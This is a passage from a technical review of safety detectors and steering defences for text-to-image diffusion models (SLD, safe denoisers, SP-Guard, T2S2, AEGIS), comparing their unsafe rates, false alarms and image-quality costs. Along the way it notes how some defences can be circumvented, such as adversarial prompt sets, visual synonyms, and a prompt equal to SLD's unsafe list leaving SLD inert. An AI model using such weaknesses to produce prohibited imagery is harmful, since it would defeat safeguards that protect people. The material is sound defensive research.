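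Networks trained on photographs don't handle latents well at first. The researchers therefore encoded a large collection of photographs as latents and trained the network to produce the same features from each latent that a standard network extracts from the photograph. They then trained it on safety labels. This preparation raised the average F1 score by 1.6 to 4.3 points, depending on the model, when they used 5,000 labelled prompts, and by at most one point when they used 50,000.

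The test set, RevGen, has 10,000 prompts about pornography, gore, five protected cartoon characters and harmless subjects. A vision-language model wrote most of them by describing real photographs. An AI model labelled the generated pictures, and a manual check of about 1,000 labels found more than 98% of them correct. Checking early had a small cost on all five models:

| Model | Steps completed | F1 points lost by checking early | Benign requests stopped, early check | Benign requests stopped, finished image |
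|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 4 of 9 | 0.3 | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 5 of 10 | 0.8 | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 5 of 10 | 0.9 | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 5 of 10 | 0.4 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| InternVL-U | 9 of 20 | 1.7 | 7.8% | 7.3% |

About halfway through the denoising run, the clean-image estimate already contains nearly everything this network can use. These results give no sign that it contains anything useful that the finished picture lacks, since the finished picture gave a better F1 score and fewer false alarms every time. This is what we would expect if the detector works on early estimates because they already look like the finished picture.

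The same study offers the best evidence that an unfinished image provides information beyond the prompt's wording. A text classifier trained to grade the risk of prompts like these flagged between 35% and 47% of the requests whose pictures turned out safe. On FLUX.2-klein, for example, only 30.5% of the pornography prompts produced a pornographic picture, and the text classifier has no way to predict these outcomes in advance.

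For Z-Image-Turbo, the published rates imply an F1 score of about 0.82 for the text classifier when it predicts unsafe pictures, compared with 0.93 for the detector that uses the unfinished image. For FLUX.2-klein, the scores are 0.74 and 0.88. The comparison is rough because the detector's score is an average over three categories. The text classifier was also trained to judge prompts. One trained to predict each model's pictures would probably do better, but it still couldn't distinguish between pictures made from the same prompt with different seeds.

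RevGen is the closest of these test sets to a collection of hard negatives because it includes harmless prompts close to the prohibited categories. Some describe characters that resemble a protected cartoon figure but are not that figure, which the policy permits. A detector that relied on general appearance should raise many false alarms on such prompts. But Wang and colleagues report one false-alarm rate for all benign requests, so the results don't show how the detector handled the lookalikes. They also don't report separate results for prompts that disguise a prohibited request.

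### A probe that imitates two detectors

Han and Lee trained a small network of about 400,000 parameters to provide a fast warning signal for a system that corrects images during generation. The network predicts the combined score of NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service directly from the clean-image estimate, because decoding the estimate and sending it to both detectors at every check would have been slow.

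The probe's training data came from 5,000 runs on prompts from I2P and COCO. Without correction, the probe's AUC was 0.96, and it missed 4% of the cases that the two detectors flagged as unsafe. With the correction system active, the AUC fell to 0.94 and the miss rate rose to 6%. The paper does not report a false-positive rate.

These figures measure how well the probe predicts the two detectors' scores for the current estimate, not the final image, so they differ from the accuracy figures for the other detectors. Early in a run, the two detectors may find nothing in the blurry estimate, and a probe that also finds nothing counts as correct even if the final image is prohibited. The probe also inherits the detectors' mistakes, such as treating red paint as blood. Han and Lee partly acknowledge this when they describe its accuracy as limited by its teachers.

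The probe needs no decoding or calls to outside services, but it doesn't reduce the number of denoising steps because the system continues every run to the end.

### When most images are safe

Most of these test sets are about half unsafe, but ordinary use is very different. Suppose that 1% of generations are unsafe, close to the rate that LlavaGuard found for safe prompts, and that a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 generations, 100 are unsafe and the detector catches 95. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 95 of its 590 alarms are right:

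95 / (95 + 495) = 16%

The published rates give similar or worse results for the same 10,000 generations:

| Detector and test | Unsafe images caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGD, unmodified I2P prompts | 95 | 2,586 | 4% |
| FlowGuard, Stable Diffusion 3 | 88 | about 800 | 10% |
| FlowGuard, Qwen-Image | 87 | about 2,700 | 3% |
| InGuard's detector, Z-Image-Turbo | 96 | 931 | 9% |

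The table understates how well FlowGuard and InGuard would perform for ordinary users, because their harmless examples include more borderline pictures than those users would request. It overstates IGD's performance, because it counts success with I2P prompts as success with unsafe images.

For half its alarms to be correct, a detector that catches 95% of unsafe images could flag only about 1% of safe ones. The rates above are all much higher. The same arithmetic applies to filters on finished images, which blocked between 4.0% and 8.8% of benign requests in the RevGen test. A larger share of alarms would be correct if many users were trying to get prohibited images. If 30% of generations were unsafe, 89% of the alarms from the detector in the first example would be correct.

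Early detection also saves less computing time when unsafe images are rare. Wukong's classifier takes 0.124 seconds, so checking 10,000 generations takes about 1,240 seconds. Stopping a run at step 10 saves roughly 6 seconds of generation. If Wukong stopped 95 unsafe runs, it would save about 570 seconds, less than half the time the checks take. False alarms would save more time, but only by blocking harmless images. The early check would save more time overall if it replaced a slower filter on finished images, but the provider would then lose the chance to catch unsafe images that the early check missed.

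A provider could also respond to an alarm without stopping the run. It could finish the image and send it to a more accurate filter, which reduces wrongful refusals but saves no denoising steps. Or it could correct the image during generation, so that a false alarm results in an altered image instead of a refusal.

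## Steering generation away from unsafe content

Steering methods correct a risky run during denoising instead of stopping it. Each method changes the predicted noise, the clean-image estimate, the encoded prompt or the output of selected attention heads.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues introduced Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) in 2022, along with the I2P prompts. It extends classifier-free guidance with a third prediction. At every step, the backbone predicts the noise without text (ê₀), with the user's prompt (êₚ) and with a fixed list of 20 unsafe subjects (êᵤ). The sampler then receives

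guided ê = ê₀ + s · [(êₚ − ê₀) − μ · (êᵤ − ê₀)]

where s is the guidance scale. The last term subtracts some of the unsafe list's noise direction. The weight μ is different for each number in the latent:

μ = min(1, k · |êₚ − êᵤ|) where êₚ − êᵤ < λ, and 0 elsewhere

A larger k makes the correction stronger, and a larger λ applies it to more of the latent. The original paper prints "max" instead of "min", but its text describes a cap, and Yu and Moon restate the formula with "min". The full method also carries part of each correction over to the next step.

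The four published settings gave these results on I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Setting | Uncorrected steps at the start | k | λ | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | – | 39% |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 9% |

The settings change several things at once, so the table can't show whether starting earlier or steering more strongly matters more. At the maximum setting, μ reaches its cap wherever the two predictions differ by as little as 0.0002, and almost every number in the latent qualifies for correction. The formula then nearly reduces to ê₀ + s · (êₚ − êᵤ), which steers away from the whole unsafe list everywhere in the picture.

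The remaining 9% roughly matches the detectors' false alarm rate. However, Yu and Moon found prompts that still produced unsafe images at the maximum setting, and they attribute this to the formula. Up to the cap, μ grows with the difference between the prediction for the prompt and the prediction for the unsafe list, so the correction is weakest where the two agree. If a user typed the unsafe list itself as the prompt, the difference would be zero and SLD would do nothing.

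### Subtracting the pull of unsafe pictures

A list of words can miss unsafe content that nobody thought to name. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a collection of unsafe images to correct the model's estimate of the clean image.

Their rule follows from the fact that an ideal estimate is an average over possible finished pictures. Suppose that, given the current latent, the picture will turn out unsafe with probability q. The ordinary estimate x̂ is then

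x̂ = (1 − q) · x̂(safe) + q · x̂(unsafe)

where the two terms on the right are averages over the safe and the unsafe pictures. Solving for the safe average gives

x̂(safe) = x̂ + β · (x̂ − x̂(unsafe)), with β = q / (1 − q)

When q is 0.2, β is 0.25. If a number in the latent has an ordinary estimate of 0.40 and an unsafe average of 0.80, its corrected value is 0.40 − 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.30. When q is 0.9, β rises to 9, so the rule changes runs that are probably unsafe far more than runs that are probably safe.

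In practice, nobody knows q or the unsafe average. Kim and colleagues approximate the unsafe average with a weighted mean of their reference pictures, giving more weight to pictures that are more likely to produce the current latent when mixed with noise. They replace β with a tuned constant times the average of these likelihoods. The result is no longer guaranteed to be safe, because the theorem applies only to the exact quantities.

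The weights in this mean are probably very uneven. For 515 unrelated pictures at a = 0.01, a rough calculation gives the closest one dozens of times the weight of the next. The method would then mostly push the run away from a single similar-looking picture, which could also affect harmless images that resemble it. Kim and colleagues apply the correction only in the early steps, because a blend of reference pictures disturbs fine detail later.

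On 1,000 adversarial nudity prompts from the MMA-Diffusion test set, the safe denoiser alone reduced the unsafe rate of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 96% to 63%. Adding it to SLD reduced the rate from 88% to 48%, and adding it to SAFREE, which removes unsafe meaning from the encoded prompt, reduced the rate from 60% to 47%. The safe denoiser added about 0.02 seconds of computation per picture. On a broader set of prompts, the average score for inappropriate content also fell, but combining the method with SAFREE made two categories slightly worse.

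In one example close to a safe-looking prompt, a request for a doll in famous paintings produced pictures in the style of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, although the prompt named neither the painter nor the painting. With four versions of the painting as the reference set, the pictures still showed the doll but no longer had that style.

### Matching the correction to the risk

SP-Guard, by Yu and Moon, keeps SLD's guidance formula but replaces μ with

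μ = h(t) · max(0, P) · M

P is the risk score from the first ten steps. The schedule h(t) is 4 when the correction begins and drops to 1 in later steps. M is 0 for 90% of the numbers in the latent and between 1 and 2 for the 10% where the unsafe text's noise direction is largest. A prompt with a risk score of 0.3 starts with weights between 1.2 and 2.4, which can exceed SLD's cap of 1. At a risk score of 0.05, the weights start between 0.2 and 0.4, so a low-risk prompt gets a gentle correction.

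Yu and Moon averaged the unsafe rates from four detectors. They also used LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, to compare each corrected picture with the original:

| | Unsafe, I2P | Unsafe, MMA-Diffusion | LPIPS, I2P | FID, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 25% | 67% | – | 19.4 |
| SLD, strong | 12% | 52% | 0.45 | 25.8 |
| SLD, maximum | 10% | 42% | 0.56 | 33.9 |
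| SP-Guard | 11% | 49% | 0.39 | 20.8 |

SP-Guard was slightly less safe than SLD's maximum setting on these prompts, but it changed the pictures much less. On Ring-A-Bell, another adversarial set, SP-Guard was safer, with an unsafe rate of 25% compared with 34% for SLD's maximum setting.

SP-Guard estimates the risk from the predicted noise. T2S2, the method in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, inspects the developing picture instead:

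1. At each of the first ten steps, it decodes the clean-image estimate and compares its CLIP vector with the vectors of prohibited terms, such as "nudity".
2. If any cosine similarity exceeds 0.19, it pauses and adjusts the encoded prompt to reduce the excess.
3. It restarts the run from the same noise with the adjusted prompt, and repeats the check up to a fixed number of times.

The adjustment minimises

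loss = Σ max(0, cos(picture, term) − 0.19)

where the sum runs over the prohibited terms. Below the threshold, the loss is zero and the prompt stays unchanged. The change to the encoded prompt c has the form c + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices that limit how many independent ways it can change.

If the layout is already settled when the detector responds, a correction made partway through the run may be too late to change it. T2S2 restarts the run and applies its new prompt from the first step, so it can still change the layout.

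With the larger of two computing budgets, T2S2 reduced the unsafe rate on the adversarial prompt set P4D from 73% to 5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAFREE reduced it only to 54%. Harmless prompts took a median of 1.8 to 1.9 seconds whatever the budget, while the median for P4D prompts ranged from 1.9 to 7.1 seconds.

The same study tested removing cartoon characters, with some prompts that describe a character without naming it. A language model recognised the target character in 84% of unmodified pictures and none of the corrected ones. Recognition of other characters fell only from 84% to 80%, whereas it was 63% under SLD's maximum setting. The study doesn't report separate results for the prompts that don't name the character.

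T2S2 has two main weaknesses. It checks only the first 10 of 28 denoising steps, so it can miss details that appear later. Its loss also doesn't reward following the prompt, so the correction sometimes replaces the subject with an abstract texture or an unrelated object, which would still count as a success if measured with a nudity detector.

None of these studies tested the visual synonyms that Huang and colleagues used. Their scores also can't be ranked against one another, because the reported unsafe rates for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 on MMA-Diffusion vary widely (96%, 73%, 67% and 48%). The 73% and 48% rates differ despite coming from the same detector, threshold and list of body parts.

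### The AEGIS gate

AEGIS, the defence by Huang and colleagues, changes the output of the attention heads that best separated visual synonyms from benign prompts. If v is a selected head's output and a is its output for the anchor prompt, the new output is

v(new) = v − α · ω · |v| · a/|a|

The strength α is 6.0 for nudity and 4.5 for violence. The gate ω determines how much of the correction applies:

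ω = min(1, max(0, cos(v, a) / 0.01))

For nudity, the formula gives:

| Cosine before | Gate | Correction, relative to the head's output | Length after, relative to before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.51 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.95 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 6.0 | 6.1 | −0.99 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 6.0 | 5.1 | −1.00 |

The gate opens in proportion to the similarity only up to a cosine of 0.01, where the two outputs are still almost perpendicular. Above that, a slight resemblance gets the same correction as a near-perfect match. Huang and colleagues write that benign prompts receive "subtle corrections" because of this proportionality, but the correction stays below a tenth of the head's output only when the cosine is below about 0.00017. At 0.005, the gate is half open and subtracts a correction three times as long as the head's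 output, which leaves the result pointing almost directly away from the anchor.

The paper doesn't specify whether AEGIS computes the cosine separately at each image position or once for the whole picture, which affects how often harmless prompts cross the threshold. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the vectors at each position have 320 to 1,280 numbers, and two random vectors of that size have a cosine above 0.01 roughly 40% of the time. With one cosine for the whole picture, random vectors would almost never reach 0.01. Real outputs aren't random, so the actual rate could be higher or lower in either case.

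AEGIS has little effect on the average quality of ordinary pictures, probably because the gate stays closed for most of them or because the corrections do little visible damage. If the gate stays closed, ordinary pictures are protected mainly by the choice of heads whose output rarely points towards the anchor, rather than by gentle correction. The distribution of gate values on harmless prompts, including lookalikes, would show which explanation is right.

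### Results on visual synonyms

Huang and colleagues compared AEGIS with 16 other defences. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the unsafe rates for visual synonyms included these:

| Defence | What it changes | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% | 65% |
| ESD | Backbone weights | 80% | 30% |
| SLD, strong | Predicted noise | 55% | 5% |
| SafeCLIP | Text encoder weights | 49% | 5% |
| SAFREE | Encoded prompt | 44% | 8% |
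| CAD | Attention heads linked to a named concept | 12% | 12% |
| AEGIS | Selected heads' output | 3% | 0% |

AEGIS has a clearer advantage for nudity than for violence. SLD and SafeCLIP each reduced the violence rate to 5%, or about 6 of the 121 prompts. SafeCLIP changes only the text encoder, so its result also weakens the claim that text-based defences can't recognise visual synonyms.

AEGIS also did best on FLUX.1-dev, though many images were still unsafe. It reduced the unsafe rate from 85% to 40% for nudity and from 58% to 26% for violence. The next best method was a negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt with the unsafe text during guidance. It reduced the rates to 67% for nudity and 43% for violence.

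The nudity comparison on FLUX.1-dev may also use different sets of prompts. The undefended rate fits the full set of 89 prompts, but nearly all the rates for the defences correspond to whole numbers out of 67. If the defence tests used fewer prompts, part of the apparent improvement could come from which prompts were left out.

Another possible advantage for AEGIS is that its designers had visual synonyms available when choosing the heads. Huang and colleagues therefore retrained three of the other defences on synonym data. For nudity, the results were:

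| Defence | Unsafe rate, before → after | CLIP score, before → after | FID, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn (text encoder) | 17% → 0% | 28.8 → 29.6 | 77.4 → 70.2 |
| ESD (backbone weights) | 80% → 0% | 30.6 → 29.6 | 69.4 → 70.5 |
| ConceptPrune (removed neurons) | 11% → 7% | 30.6 → 29.9 | 72.3 → 82.9 |
| AEGIS, for comparison | 3% | 30.2 | 69.0 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that retraining lowers the unsafe rate but clearly reduces quality. This is true of ConceptPrune and, to a lesser extent, ESD, but AdvUnlearn improved on both quality measures. Two retrained defences also had a lower unsafe rate than AEGIS, which kept a small lead in picture quality. The synonym data therefore seems to account for much of AEGIS's original advantage, at least for nudity.

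The corresponding violence results are less reliable. All three figures for retrained AdvUnlearn on violence are identical to those for retrained ConceptPrune on nudity. The shared unsafe rate, 6.74%, is 6 of the 89 nudity prompts but does not match any whole number of the 121 violence prompts, which suggests a copying error.

In a test against an attacker who knew how AEGIS worked, its unsafe rate stayed near zero.

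### The cost to harmless prompts

Most of these studies use FID and the CLIP score to measure the damage to harmless pictures. By those measures, the newer methods appear to do little damage. AEGIS lowered the CLIP score only slightly, and the safe denoiser improved SAFREE's FID from 25.3 to 22.6. AEGIS adds about 0.9 seconds to a 3.1-second generation.

Neither measure checks whether a picture has the right number of objects or the right colours. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used a test called TIFA, which asks questions about the objects, counts, attributes and relationships that the prompt specifies. They examined defences that retrain the text encoder, including one called DES:

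| | Base model | DES |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 17.2 | 16.2 |
| CLIP score | 26.5 | 25.5 |
| TIFA score | 76.3 | 71.6 |

FID improved even though the model followed its prompts less accurately. The TIFA score fell by 6.2% overall and by 13.0% for prompts about food. In one example, the CLIP score was higher for a picture that got the requested details wrong.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the encoded prompts, which are closer together after safety training and have different nearest neighbours. This may make "three dogs" and "two dogs" harder to tell apart. When the team added training terms that preserve the original spacing, the TIFA score recovered to 75.4 and the average unsafe rate was 1.2%.

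AEGIS, SP-Guard and the safe denoiser don't change the text encoder, so this explanation doesn't apply to them. T2S2 changes the encoded prompt, but only for runs that cross its threshold. All four could still lose details in other ways that FID and the CLIP score wouldn't detect, and none of their papers reports TIFA results. There is some direct evidence for SLD, since people judged that its images matched the prompt at least as well as the unmodified ones in about 60% of comparisons.

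### When safety directions conflict

Providers usually want to block several kinds of content at once, but a correction for one kind can weaken the correction for another. *When Safety Collides* (2026) tested this by running SLD with the unsafe terms for one category at a time and then with all of them together. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts:

| Category steered away from | Unsafe rate, sexual prompts | Unsafe rate, violent prompts |
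|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| All categories together | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering away from the matching category nearly eliminated the sexual content, but most of that benefit disappeared when the list covered every category. Steering away from hate seemed to make sexual content slightly more common, though the five-point rise could be chance. The problem was milder in Stable Diffusion 3, where steering away from the matching category reduced the rate on sexual prompts from 51.0% to 7.8%, while using the full list reduced it to 18.2%.

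Combining safety directions can weaken them. If seven directions have the same length and are all perpendicular to one another, their average contains only one-seventh of each. If some oppose each other, they also partly cancel. SLD encodes all the terms as a single text instead of averaging them, but the directions measured in *When Safety Collides* also diverge and partly cancel when combined.

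The proposed fix compares each category's noise direction with the prompt's at every step and applies only the closest match. At a guidance scale of 10, this reduced SLD's unsafe rate from 27.4% to 13.3% on a multi-category test set, and from 15.4% to 12.3% on I2P. FID and the CLIP score barely changed. The fix may work less well for a picture that is both sexual and violent, because it corrects only one category at a time.

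T2S2 had a similar problem with multiple prohibited concepts. When it prohibited only nudity, 23% of the images from P4D prompts were unsafe and the FID was 13.0. Prohibiting two cartoon characters as well had little effect, but then adding Picasso's style raised the unsafe rate to 34% and the FID to 27.2. AEGIS uses separate anchors and heads for nudity and violence, but Huang and colleagues don't report what happens when both corrections run together.

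### What a successful correction says about the mechanism

If changing part of a model prevents prohibited images, that part can influence whether they appear, but the prohibited content may still originate elsewhere. Retrained ESD eliminated the flagged nudity on visual synonyms by changing backbone weights, and retrained AdvUnlearn did so by changing the text encoder. If a successful correction always identified the source, the nudity would have to originate in the backbone, the text encoder, and the heads that AEGIS steers.

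Steering away from one kind of harm can also reduce another. In *When Safety Collides*, steering violent prompts away from illegal activity lowered the unsafe rate by 34 points, and steering them away from sexual content lowered it by 26. These categories may share features with violence, or steering may have made the images less recognisable. Either way, the drop isn't good evidence that a steering direction represents the harm it is named after.

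Huang and colleagues report that subtracting the part of the selected heads' output that lies along the anchor's direction can leave the prohibited content in the picture. AEGIS applies a correction several times stronger, which often reverses the heads' output. If the content passed only through these heads, and mainly along that direction, subtraction should have been enough. The content may therefore also travel through other heads or along other directions, and the stronger correction may suppress it by changing the picture more broadly. The many unsafe pictures that FLUX.1-dev still produces with AEGIS fit this explanation, although better-chosen heads or an even stronger correction might remove more of them.

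The results show that changing a small share of the heads can produce a different picture from the same prompt and starting noise, often without obvious damage to ordinary images. That makes the heads useful for control, even if they don't explain how a harmless description becomes a prohibited picture.

Varying when AEGIS applies its correction would provide a more specific test. AEGIS acts at every step, but delayed convergence implies that visual synonyms resemble benign prompts at first. If so, the gate should stay mostly closed in the early steps, and applying AEGIS only after the similarity starts to rise should work almost as well as applying it throughout. If correcting only the early steps removed most of the prohibited content instead, the selected heads would already be affecting the outcome before the similarity started to rise.
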